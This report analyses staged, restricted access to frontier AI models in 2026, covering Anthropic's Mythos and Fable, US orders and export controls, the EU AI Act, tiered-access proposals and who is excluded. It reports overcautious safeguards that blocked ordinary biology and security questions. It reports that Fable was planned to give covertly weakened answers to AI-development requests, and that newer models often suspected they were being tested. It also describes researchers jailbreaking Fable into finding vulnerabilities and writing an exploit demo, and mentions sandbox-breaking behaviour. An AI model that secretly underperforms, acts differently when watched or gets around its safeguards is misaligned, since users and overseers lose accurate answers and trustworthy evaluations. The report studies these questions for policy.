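The model is too pessimistic about repairs made after parity, which it counts as worthless. Attackers need time to learn a new AI model, search for flaws and choose targets, so a flaw repaired in month five is still worth repairing if nobody would have used it until month nine.

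### Do attackers already have the ability?

If other models can already do the same work, a restricted stage buys no time and mainly inconveniences defenders. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding software vulnerabilities than other models. He calls Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and complains that almost none of the flaws have been patched and that Anthropic won't release the details.

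Anthropic concedes part of this in its May update, which says that many generally available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that they are worse at exploiting what they find. The update also cites AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. So Schneier could be right about finding flaws while Mythos still had a real lead in turning them into attacks. In that case, the restricted stage delayed wider access to Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, and defenders outside the programme could have started looking for flaws with public models straight away.

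Another reason for doubt is that VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used only two of them. The flaws may never have been very useful to attackers, or the programme may have succeeded in getting them repaired before anyone used them. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often attackers exploit similar flaws that people found by other means and reported with the same secrecy.

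A restricted stage can be worthwhile even if it gives defenders a lead over only some attackers. An intelligence service with an equivalent model is dangerous, but it probably has fewer targets than thousands of criminals would. An organisation that an intelligence service particularly wants to attack benefits less, because it may never have had a lead over that service. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, expects malicious actors to have models that find unknown vulnerabilities in the near term, and advises leaders in every organisation to prepare now.

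A commentary from the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that finding and patching bugs is still the basic job and a more effective strategy than tiering access. This is a good objection to a developer that restricts a model and does nothing else. But patching takes time, and based on the simple model, a few extra months might matter to the people doing it. Restricting access conflicts with patching only if it keeps the AI model from the people who would write the patches.

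### Does secrecy slow everyone else down?

During a restricted stage, most defenders cannot see for themselves what the model can do. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support managed access, admit that it makes a developer's claims hard to verify. A hospital's head of security who has read only a company's announcement will struggle to get money for new defences, especially if respected experts call the announcement hype. CSIS wants these questions discussed in public, not only between technology companies and the executive branch.

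Some secrecy is unavoidable, since attackers could exploit a flaw published before it is repaired. The software industry's convention is to wait 90 days after a discovery before publishing the details, or around 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This justifies hiding the details of particular flaws for a while, but not hiding what the model can do, how the developer tested it, or how many flaws remain open.

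Anthropic's ledger is meant to give outsiders something to check in the meantime. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. This would reveal a report that Anthropic had rewritten, but it can't show that a flaw was serious or that another model would have missed it.

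Announcing a restricted model can also speed up preparation. According to Ee and Kraprayoon, the US Treasury urged major banks to test their systems before Mythos became public, which it could hardly have done if Anthropic had kept the model secret. A warning is less useful to smaller organisations. Ee and Kraprayoon expect hospitals, utilities and port authorities to need tools that fit their own systems, and engineers to help install them. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, accordingly describes Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access programme as important but limited in scope.

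## What can governments require or forbid?

A developer normally sets its own stages and can change them at any time. No federal law required Google to wait 13 days before selling Gemini 4 Carbon to subscribers, or OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But in 2026 the US government began to influence who could use new models and when, first by agreement and then, for almost three weeks, by order. The European Union instead uses published rules that require developers to reduce risks but mostly let them choose how.

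In May the U.S. Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic had already been working with federal testers for nearly two years.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework, and its official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three things the framework should let developers do:

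1. Ask the government whether a model they are building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. Work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early.

The order places the government's 30-day review before a model's release to "other trusted partners", much earlier than news reports usually said, which was before public release. Had Anthropic followed this sequence with Mythos Preview, the government would have had the model before the Glasswing partners did, weeks ahead of the public announcement. The order doesn't say how long the partner stage should last. A draft from May allowed 90 days for the government's review, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI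 executive order*.

The order can also widen access. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The order rules this out, since nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argues that the president had little choice, because existing national-security laws give no obvious basis for forcing companies to submit models and anything stronger needs Congress. China, by contrast, has required filings for generative AI services since 2023.

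But while the clause creates no new power, it doesn't cancel any that agencies already have, and another part of the order expressly preserves those. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that the clause doesn't address export controls and that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models.

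### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The directive reached Anthropic on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, which may be why the directive covered employees.

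The directive barred only foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check nationality.

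It was also a new use of these controls. An earlier regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, had covered the weights of certain models until the government rescinded it in 2025. Fable's users received only answers, not weights. Because Anthropic complied, the episode did not settle whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export.

The government said little in public about its reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities but didn't detail the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Officials had been worried about such models since Anthropic's warnings about Mythos in the spring. David Sacks, co-leader of the president's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive had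 told Washington he had "created a cyber weapon".

The report behind the directive came from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers had prompted Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

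If these results are right, the directive kept foreigners away from an ability they could already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former chief security officer of Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. He called the government's action "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the goal was to beat China in AI, and said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for it.

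The government's haste is easier to defend than its evidence. It can make sense to suspend a hosted model first and investigate afterwards, because a mistaken suspension can be reversed and a successful attack on a power grid can't. But officials needed some reason to think the technique unlocked something dangerous, and they could have learned a lot from a quick comparison with older models.

Anthropic also objected that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can rule out narrow jailbreaks, which unlock only a few specific behaviours. This is a good argument against a suspension over the Amazon technique, but it would be a poor one if the suspension were over a universal jailbreak, which would remove the main difference between Fable and Mythos.

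### How the two models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore it to a set of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress".

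Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable but came back first, because Anthropic controlled its risk mainly by choosing who could use it. Limiting access to a small group of American defenders also satisfied the government's demand about nationality. Fable was for everyone, so it depended on the safeguards that Amazon's report had called into question.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier helped resolve the dispute more than it reduced the danger.

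The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos while Anthropic negotiated with the government about wider access.

Afterwards, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and quick warnings about significant jailbreaks. It also began drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four questions:

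- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first question, whatever it scored on the others. A government could use such a scale to announce in advance what would justify a suspension. The draft describes how Anthropic would respond to the worst jailbreaks, but it doesn't give a score at which a government should step in. The companies writing it are among those that a strict threshold would hurt.

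### About 20 approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI announced that the administration had asked it to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol. About 20 customers, whom OpenAI didn't name, could use the model at first. The public release followed 13 days later, on 9 July.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. O'Brien reports for the Associated Press that the administration approved the customers. OpenAI's statement, quoted in Combs's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, refers only to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The government would have much less power if it only received the list than if it could remove names from it.

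OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. The company accepted the preview as the fastest way to a broad release, but did not want this sort of process to "become the long-term default". Anthropic, by contrast, said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

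Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that political appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." At least 100 AI executives, cybersecurity experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director about the administration's actions. John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE worried that a few people would control a powerful means of expression without democratic accountability.

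The June order did not oblige OpenAI to agree to the request, but the company agreed two weeks after the Commerce Department had effectively taken its main competitor's newest models off the market. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, calls the resulting arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. For a company about to launch a product, a request may differ little from an order if the government can issue the order the next day.

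### The framework that stayed secret

The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time, but wouldn't disclose its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials went through it with invited companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, and quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

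People briefed on the meetings told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) what the framework contained:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models and expressly doesn't restrict them after release.
- The government keeps a model under review in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
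- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This would avoid the problem with Mistral Large 4, whose early testers had a version that was still changing. But a company may then learn of a serious objection only when the model is almost ready to sell.

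The framework's biggest gap is that it excludes open models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) notes that this leaves out the Chinese open-weight releases that worry Washington most. Including them might achieve little, since a Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer a model for an American review. American developers of open models complain that customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved, and that excluded developers can't earn that approval.

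Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that excluding open models will be harder to defend if they approach the cyber abilities of the best closed ones. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on 5 August that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

It makes sense to keep the tests classified, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them or to appear less capable than it is. This doesn't explain why the rules are also secret. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, and a company could know how long a review lasts, who decides and which models qualify without seeing any test questions. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the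 framework. Large companies had been able to read it, while most open-source developers had not had a preview.

The White House still hadn't published the framework on 13 October, when Conner listed the basic questions that remained open, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. No text is known to have been published in the following weeks. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who had put the June order into effect, lost his post in November.

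By then the administration was focusing on a different document, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these requires a company to release a model in stages or gives the government a say in who uses it. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, though Trump called it "morally binding".

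The companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire the external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A binding American system would need a new law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised more oversight of AI companies, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what form that will take.

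### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A developer outside the EU has the same duties if it puts the model on the European market.

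The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to meet these duties. Its safety chapter calls for signatories to choose measures that suit the model's risks and release method and that withstand attempts to defeat them. Staged access to the model is one of its examples. A developer might limit the API to vetted users, widen access as post-launch monitoring produces results, or hold back the downloadable weights at first.

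The Code lists staging only as an example, so it doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Other examples include filtering the training data, filtering requests and answers, and training the model to refuse. A company could open a model to everyone on the first day and still comply if its other measures reduced the risk enough. Staging a release might not be enough to comply if the company's safeguards were weak.

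The Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it meets the same legal duties, and may face more questions about how it does so.

The duties have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, through an API if necessary. If it has serious and well-founded concerns about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, usually after talks in which the company can offer commitments. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,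 whichever is higher.

The Commission could therefore force a developer to do roughly what Anthropic did in June. But it would be acting under a published law that names the grounds and the maximum penalty, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The process would also be slower, because an investigation involves document requests, tests and talks. The Act also applies to downloadable models. Its exemption for open-source developers doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid the strictest duties by publishing the weights.

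### Tiers run by a regulator

Neither the American nor the European system specifies which users should get which model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide this. It has one tier for learning, with open weights and anonymous use. In another tier, for research and development, users register and face more checks for more capable models. The top tier, for systems near the frontier, is open only to vetted organisations with an approved purpose.

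A system is rated on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record, and the highest of the four ratings sets its tier. Suppose a company builds a tutoring agent that is no more capable than a schoolteacher but can work for days and act on other computer systems without asking. Its purpose and capability might both put it in the lowest tier, but its autonomy puts it in the top one. A company couldn't get a powerful model into a lower tier by calling it educational.

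| | Tiers run by a developer | Tiers run by a regulator under MAIAM |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | Each company, for its own models | A public or independent body that publishes them |
| Who checks the evidence | The company, sometimes with testers it has invited | The body, which audits the developer's claims about use and safety |
| Consistency | Tiers differ from company to company | One scale for all developers |
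| Weights of the most capable models | The company decides whether to publish them | Not publicly downloadable |
| How the rules change | At the company's discretion | Not specified |

The main gain would be accountability. A developer that sells access has a financial reason to judge its model safe enough for a larger group that a regulator doesn't have. Published criteria would also let a rejected applicant or a worried outsider point to a misapplied rule. When Anthropic decides with the US government who gets Specialized Access, outsiders can't do this well because they don't see the reasons for each decision.

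But the GPT-5.6 preview shows that government involvement doesn't guarantee any of these benefits. About 20 customers got the model under unpublished criteria, and outsiders didn't learn who they were. A regulator is more accountable than a company only if it has a duty to explain its decisions.

MAIAM leaves much of the difficult work to the future regulator. It expresses the permitted breadth of access as a number between 0 (nobody) and 1 (unrestricted, anonymous download) that falls as risk rises, but it gives no way to calculate this number for a real model. It doesn't specify how much risk the regulator should tolerate, or which test result separates the second tier from the third. It also doesn't set deadlines for decisions or describe how a developer or user could appeal.

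MAIAM also doesn't settle how to treat safeguards such as Fable's classifiers. If the regulator measured the underlying model, Fable and Mythos would presumably both go in the top tier, and the public would lose access to Fable. The general sale of GPT-6.2 Astra would also end, so MAIAM would restrict access far more than companies do today. If the regulator instead measured what users can get from the product, Fable might go in a lower tier until somebody found a universal jailbreak.

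The proposal acknowledges several weaknesses. The science of testing models is young, restricting the best models leaves their abilities to fewer people, weights leak, and some developers in some countries will publish regardless. It recommends a standards body for access across borders, modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules that internet software follows. But companies mostly adopt internet standards so that their products work with everyone else's. A developer that wants to publish powerful weights has no such reason to follow an access standard, so governments would have to enforce it, and the developer could move to a country that didn't.

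### Withdrawing a service and recalling weights

The June directive took effect quickly because one company controlled the service. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that both models were off by the next day. Anthropic was able to bring Fable back 18 days later with a new classifier for every user. Neither step required users' cooperation. Cloud partners such as Amazon and Google also offered the models, but a handful of large companies can comply with an order almost as easily as one.

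Suppose the European Commission decided that Mistral Large 4 was too dangerous. It could order Mistral, a French company, to switch off its own API and remove the official download page. The authorities could also act against websites that host copies and businesses that sell the model as a service. But most people who had already downloaded the model's files would be outside the EU or unknown to the authorities.

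The AI Act's terms "withdrawal" and "recall" fit a hosted service or a physical product better than a file. Withdrawing an AI system means preventing its further supply, and recalling one means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A regulator can withdraw weights from the sites it can reach, but it has no practical way to recall them.

In the US, too, export rules generally don't cover software already published for anyone to download, and the White House framework reportedly doesn't apply to open models after release. To keep certain weights from foreign nationals, the US government would have to act before the developer published them.

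Governments can still punish people for what they do with a model after it is published. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and it does not distinguish between hosted and downloaded models.

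## Who is left out, and at what cost?

A government order took Mythos 5 away from some people in June, but many more lack such models because a developer hasn't approved them as users. The harm varies a great deal. A security company may lose customers to a rival that has the model, while a student whose biology question goes to a weaker model may lose a few minutes.

### Security companies and banks

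Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, published in June. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios argues that they now also compete on access to models, which gives AI developers influence over which companies succeed. Selective access also benefits developers commercially, since they can sell hacking abilities to other customers while keeping them from criminals.

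The best figures on what a company loses without access come from Anthropic, which tested its models on 1,829 already public vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, a difference of about 150 vulnerabilities. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

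A developer's own test and an anonymous customer's account are weak evidence, and some of those flaws may have been described in the models' training data. But even a modest advantage could matter to a company that sells its ability to find flaws others miss. A company without approval also doesn't get Opus with its safeguards off, so its disadvantage may be larger.

Anthropic also sells its own code scanner, Claude Security. Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it without joining the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which helps companies that only want to check their own code. But a company that sells a competing scanner has to ask Anthropic for access to the same model. Anthropic is not known to have refused a competitor for commercial reasons, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were in the first Glasswing group. Still, a company that Anthropic did reject would have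 trouble telling whether the reason was commercial or related to safety.

Banks had a similar complaint in April. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank that Anthropic had publicly named as having access to Mythos, although a source said Bank of America had been testing it from the start, according to Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic*. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to get access to the model, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse.

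### Individuals and small organisations

Small organisations have more trouble proving that they qualify for Mythos than paying for it. TecAdmin lists Mythos 5.2 at the same price as the public Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. But individuals can apply only for the lowest of Anthropic's three cyber tiers, and a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation has to assemble several kinds of evidence.

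Much of the work of applying for access takes about as long for a small applicant as for a large one. If an application takes 40 hours (an invented figure), that is nearly seven hours per person at a six-person firm and four minutes per person at a 600-person firm. The larger firm probably already has lawyers, managed devices and background checks.

Asking for proof of past work also favours established firms. Someone who has just started a testing business can't produce a client's report, and may struggle to win a first client from competitors that have the model. Many other organisations never apply. A rural hospital with one IT technician may not know the programme exists, and wouldn't be counted even if Anthropic published how many applicants it rejects.

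Limits on what people may do with a model can also exclude them. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, give the example of restricting fine-tuning that would improve a model in languages it handles poorly. Such a limit has little effect on English speakers, but people who depend on the model in one of those languages have to wait for the developer to improve it.

### Waiting outside the United States

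Some European officials welcomed the restrictions at first. In April Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), praised Anthropic for holding Mythos back while it considered safeguards, according to Investor.bg's *ЕЦБ проучва AI модела Mythos на Anthropic заедно с ръководителите на банките*. But the ECB was about to ask euro-area banks how dangerous the model was, and European banks were still waiting for access to it. Some banks and officials hoped to learn more about the model informally at that week's World Bank and International Monetary Fund meetings.

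A source had expected European banks to get access within days, but they still didn't have it in May. Rzeczpospolita's *UE walczy o Mythosa. Amerykanie odcięli Europę od cybertarczy AI* described an angry reaction in the European Parliament. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member, said Europe couldn't claim to be autonomous if Washington decided which models it could use. Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's economy minister, said talks had made limited progress.

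Japan had more success getting access. Its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had agreed that three large banks (MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho) could have the model. The head of Israel's cyber directorate, Yossi Karadi, was also asking for it, to protect government networks from hackers backed by Iran. Anthropic said in June that it chose new members by how much harm an attack on them could do, but Bessent's role suggests that diplomacy also mattered.

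The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became the first EU body with access at the start of June, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026). That access was probably to Mythos Preview, since Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September, three months after the first partners. Brussels had been negotiating for access, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The US government lifted its export controls on 30 June, so they account for less than three weeks of the wait.

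If open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, the three months ENISA missed were three-quarters of the head start that Mythos 5 was supposed to give defenders. ENISA may have kept access to the older Preview in the meantime, which would reduce the loss.

Professionals abroad may have had even fewer options. *Claude Fable 5.1 Review*, a post on a personal blog, says Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences were open only to US applicants in early September. If so, a qualified penetration tester in Munich couldn't have joined, whatever evidence they provided.

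Exclusion may also cost American developers some business. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, raised the June ban with the Trump administration and said Europe needed the models to find weaknesses in its technology supply chains. She also wanted Europe to build its own AI and rely less on single companies. A bank that has lost access once has good reason to consider a European model next time, even if it is weaker.

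### Researchers who test the models

A security company wants a model that will help it test other people's software. AI safety researchers want to know whether the model itself is safe, and black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs, isn't enough for that. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument. White-box access also lets researchers examine the weights and the calculations inside the model, and retrain it.

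A black-box tester looking for a jailbreak has to guess which wording will work. With white-box access, the tester can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, and so find failures that guesswork misses. Retraining can bring out abilities that a model's refusals hide. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see how the developer had trained the model and what its own tests had found. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or through a special interface, so the developer wouldn't have to publish the weights.

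This argument is stronger for the newest models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. It therefore also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, and research into the models' internal workings. An outsider with an ordinary account can't use any of these methods.

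In June, outsiders briefly couldn't trust even the answers they got from Fable 5. Anthropic had planned for the model to give worse answers, without telling the user, to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared this would stop academics from measuring the model properly. If Fable did badly at designing a training run, for example, a researcher wouldn't know whether it lacked the ability or Anthropic had weakened the answer. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepts the split between Fable and Mythos but objects to this rule on competition grounds, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding developers to build rival applications on Windows.

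Anthropic gave in a day after the launch, saying it would send such requests openly to Opus 4.8 and, as Willison records, return a reason for refusals through the API. It explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, whereas it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and block fewer harmless requests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "we made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might now see more mistaken blocks. This is still better for researchers, because they can leave the blocked requests out of their results instead of having hidden blocks spoil them.

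Researchers can also lose their accounts, because testing whether a model will help a stalker means asking it to, which may break the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the risk of suspension or a lawsuit deters people who test models in good faith. It proposes a legal safe harbour, in which developers promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find, and a technical one, in which developers promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts for the research.

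In 2026 developers mostly give deeper access to testers they have picked. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. Anthropic has announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on "embedded" evaluation. Bug bounties reach more people, but the developer decides which faults it will pay for. The CVP and OpenAI's Daybreak approve people to do security work with a model, which is different from protecting people who investigate the model itself. These schemes therefore still offer little to critics whom no developer has invited.

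### Harmless requests

Anthropic later said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. A journalist at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and got an answer from a weaker model. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said ordinary cancer terminology had set off the safeguards, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

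Anthropic's launch average of blocks in less than 5% of sessions could mean that every user encountered a block in one session out of 20, or that one user in 20 encountered a block in every session. The complaints suggest that the experience of people in biology and security is closer to the second case.

The company has since reported several improvements:

| Date in 2026 | Version | What Anthropic claims |
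|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Fable 5, updated | About 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology requests |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions; roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity per session for some users |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1: about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology |

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) is the source of the September figures. The 85% may describe the same improvement as the August figure. If both cybersecurity reductions apply to the same user, 100 blocks under Fable 5 would fall to 40 under Fable 5.1 and 16 under Fable 5.2.

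Help Net Security describes the 55% as a fall in blocks, which could happen either because the classifier mistakenly blocks fewer harmless requests or because it lets more harmful ones through. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would mean the fall is mostly in mistaken blocks. The result comes from early testing in Anthropic's own apps, so API customers may see something different.

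No independent measurement of the error rate is known. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* mentions an unnamed outside evaluation in which a request for a plan to secure an application went to Opus 4.8. That one case shows that Fable 5.2 can still divert defensive work, but not how often. An outside group could measure the rate by sending each version the same few thousand harmless requests written by nurses, teachers and system administrators.

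People whose requests go to a weaker model still get an answer, which is good enough for a question like "What is protein?", but professionals lose more. In August Anthropic said Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The company has since opened its Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets biologists at approved organisations use Mythos, but others still have the public safeguards. Some customers leave, and Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

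### Would open weights solve the problem?

Publishing the weights would remove the selection problem. A Spanish bank wouldn't need approval from Anthropic or Washington, and no order could take the model away from it. Researchers could study the model's internals without an invitation, and a small security company could build on it without applying to a competitor. Supporters of open release can also argue that serious attackers will have a comparable model within months, so restrictions mostly hold back honest people.

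An early open release could hurt many of the people it is meant to help. A rural hospital needs hardware to run the model, staff to check the flaws it finds, and time to install the patches, while a criminal group needs only one flaw that the hospital hasn't fixed. If both get the model on the same day, the hospital may be worse off than when neither had it. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes in his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that an open-source licence alone doesn't put a system within most people's reach.

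This reply is convincing for a model that can do real damage and has no equal, but it gets weaker as comparable models spread. Open release also helps researchers less than it might seem to. They can develop their methods on an older open-weight model, but they need access to the latest Mythos to find out whether it is safe.

### Partial remedies

Usage credits, such as the $35 million Anthropic announced for open-source security, help people who have access but can't afford to use it, but they don't help anyone whose application for access was rejected.

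Reserving places for open-source maintainers would help people whom the present rules fit badly. A volunteer may have no employer or registered business, but it is usually easy to check who has permission to publish new versions of a widely used program. Anthropic could accept that permission as proof of purpose and limit the maintainer's use of the model to that program's code. Someone might take over a neglected project to get a place, so monitoring would still be necessary.

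Publishing criteria would be a small burden for developers. Kembery and colleagues recommended that developers state in advance what would lead them to widen access to a model, narrow it or not release the model at all, partly for the sake of people who rely on it. The CVP's entry rules now specify what evidence applicants should provide. To test the charge of favouritism, outsiders would also need to know how many applicants Anthropic accepts and how long they wait, broken down by country, size and line of business. Detailed rules make it easier to fake an application, but Anthropic already asks for independent evidence in its higher tiers.

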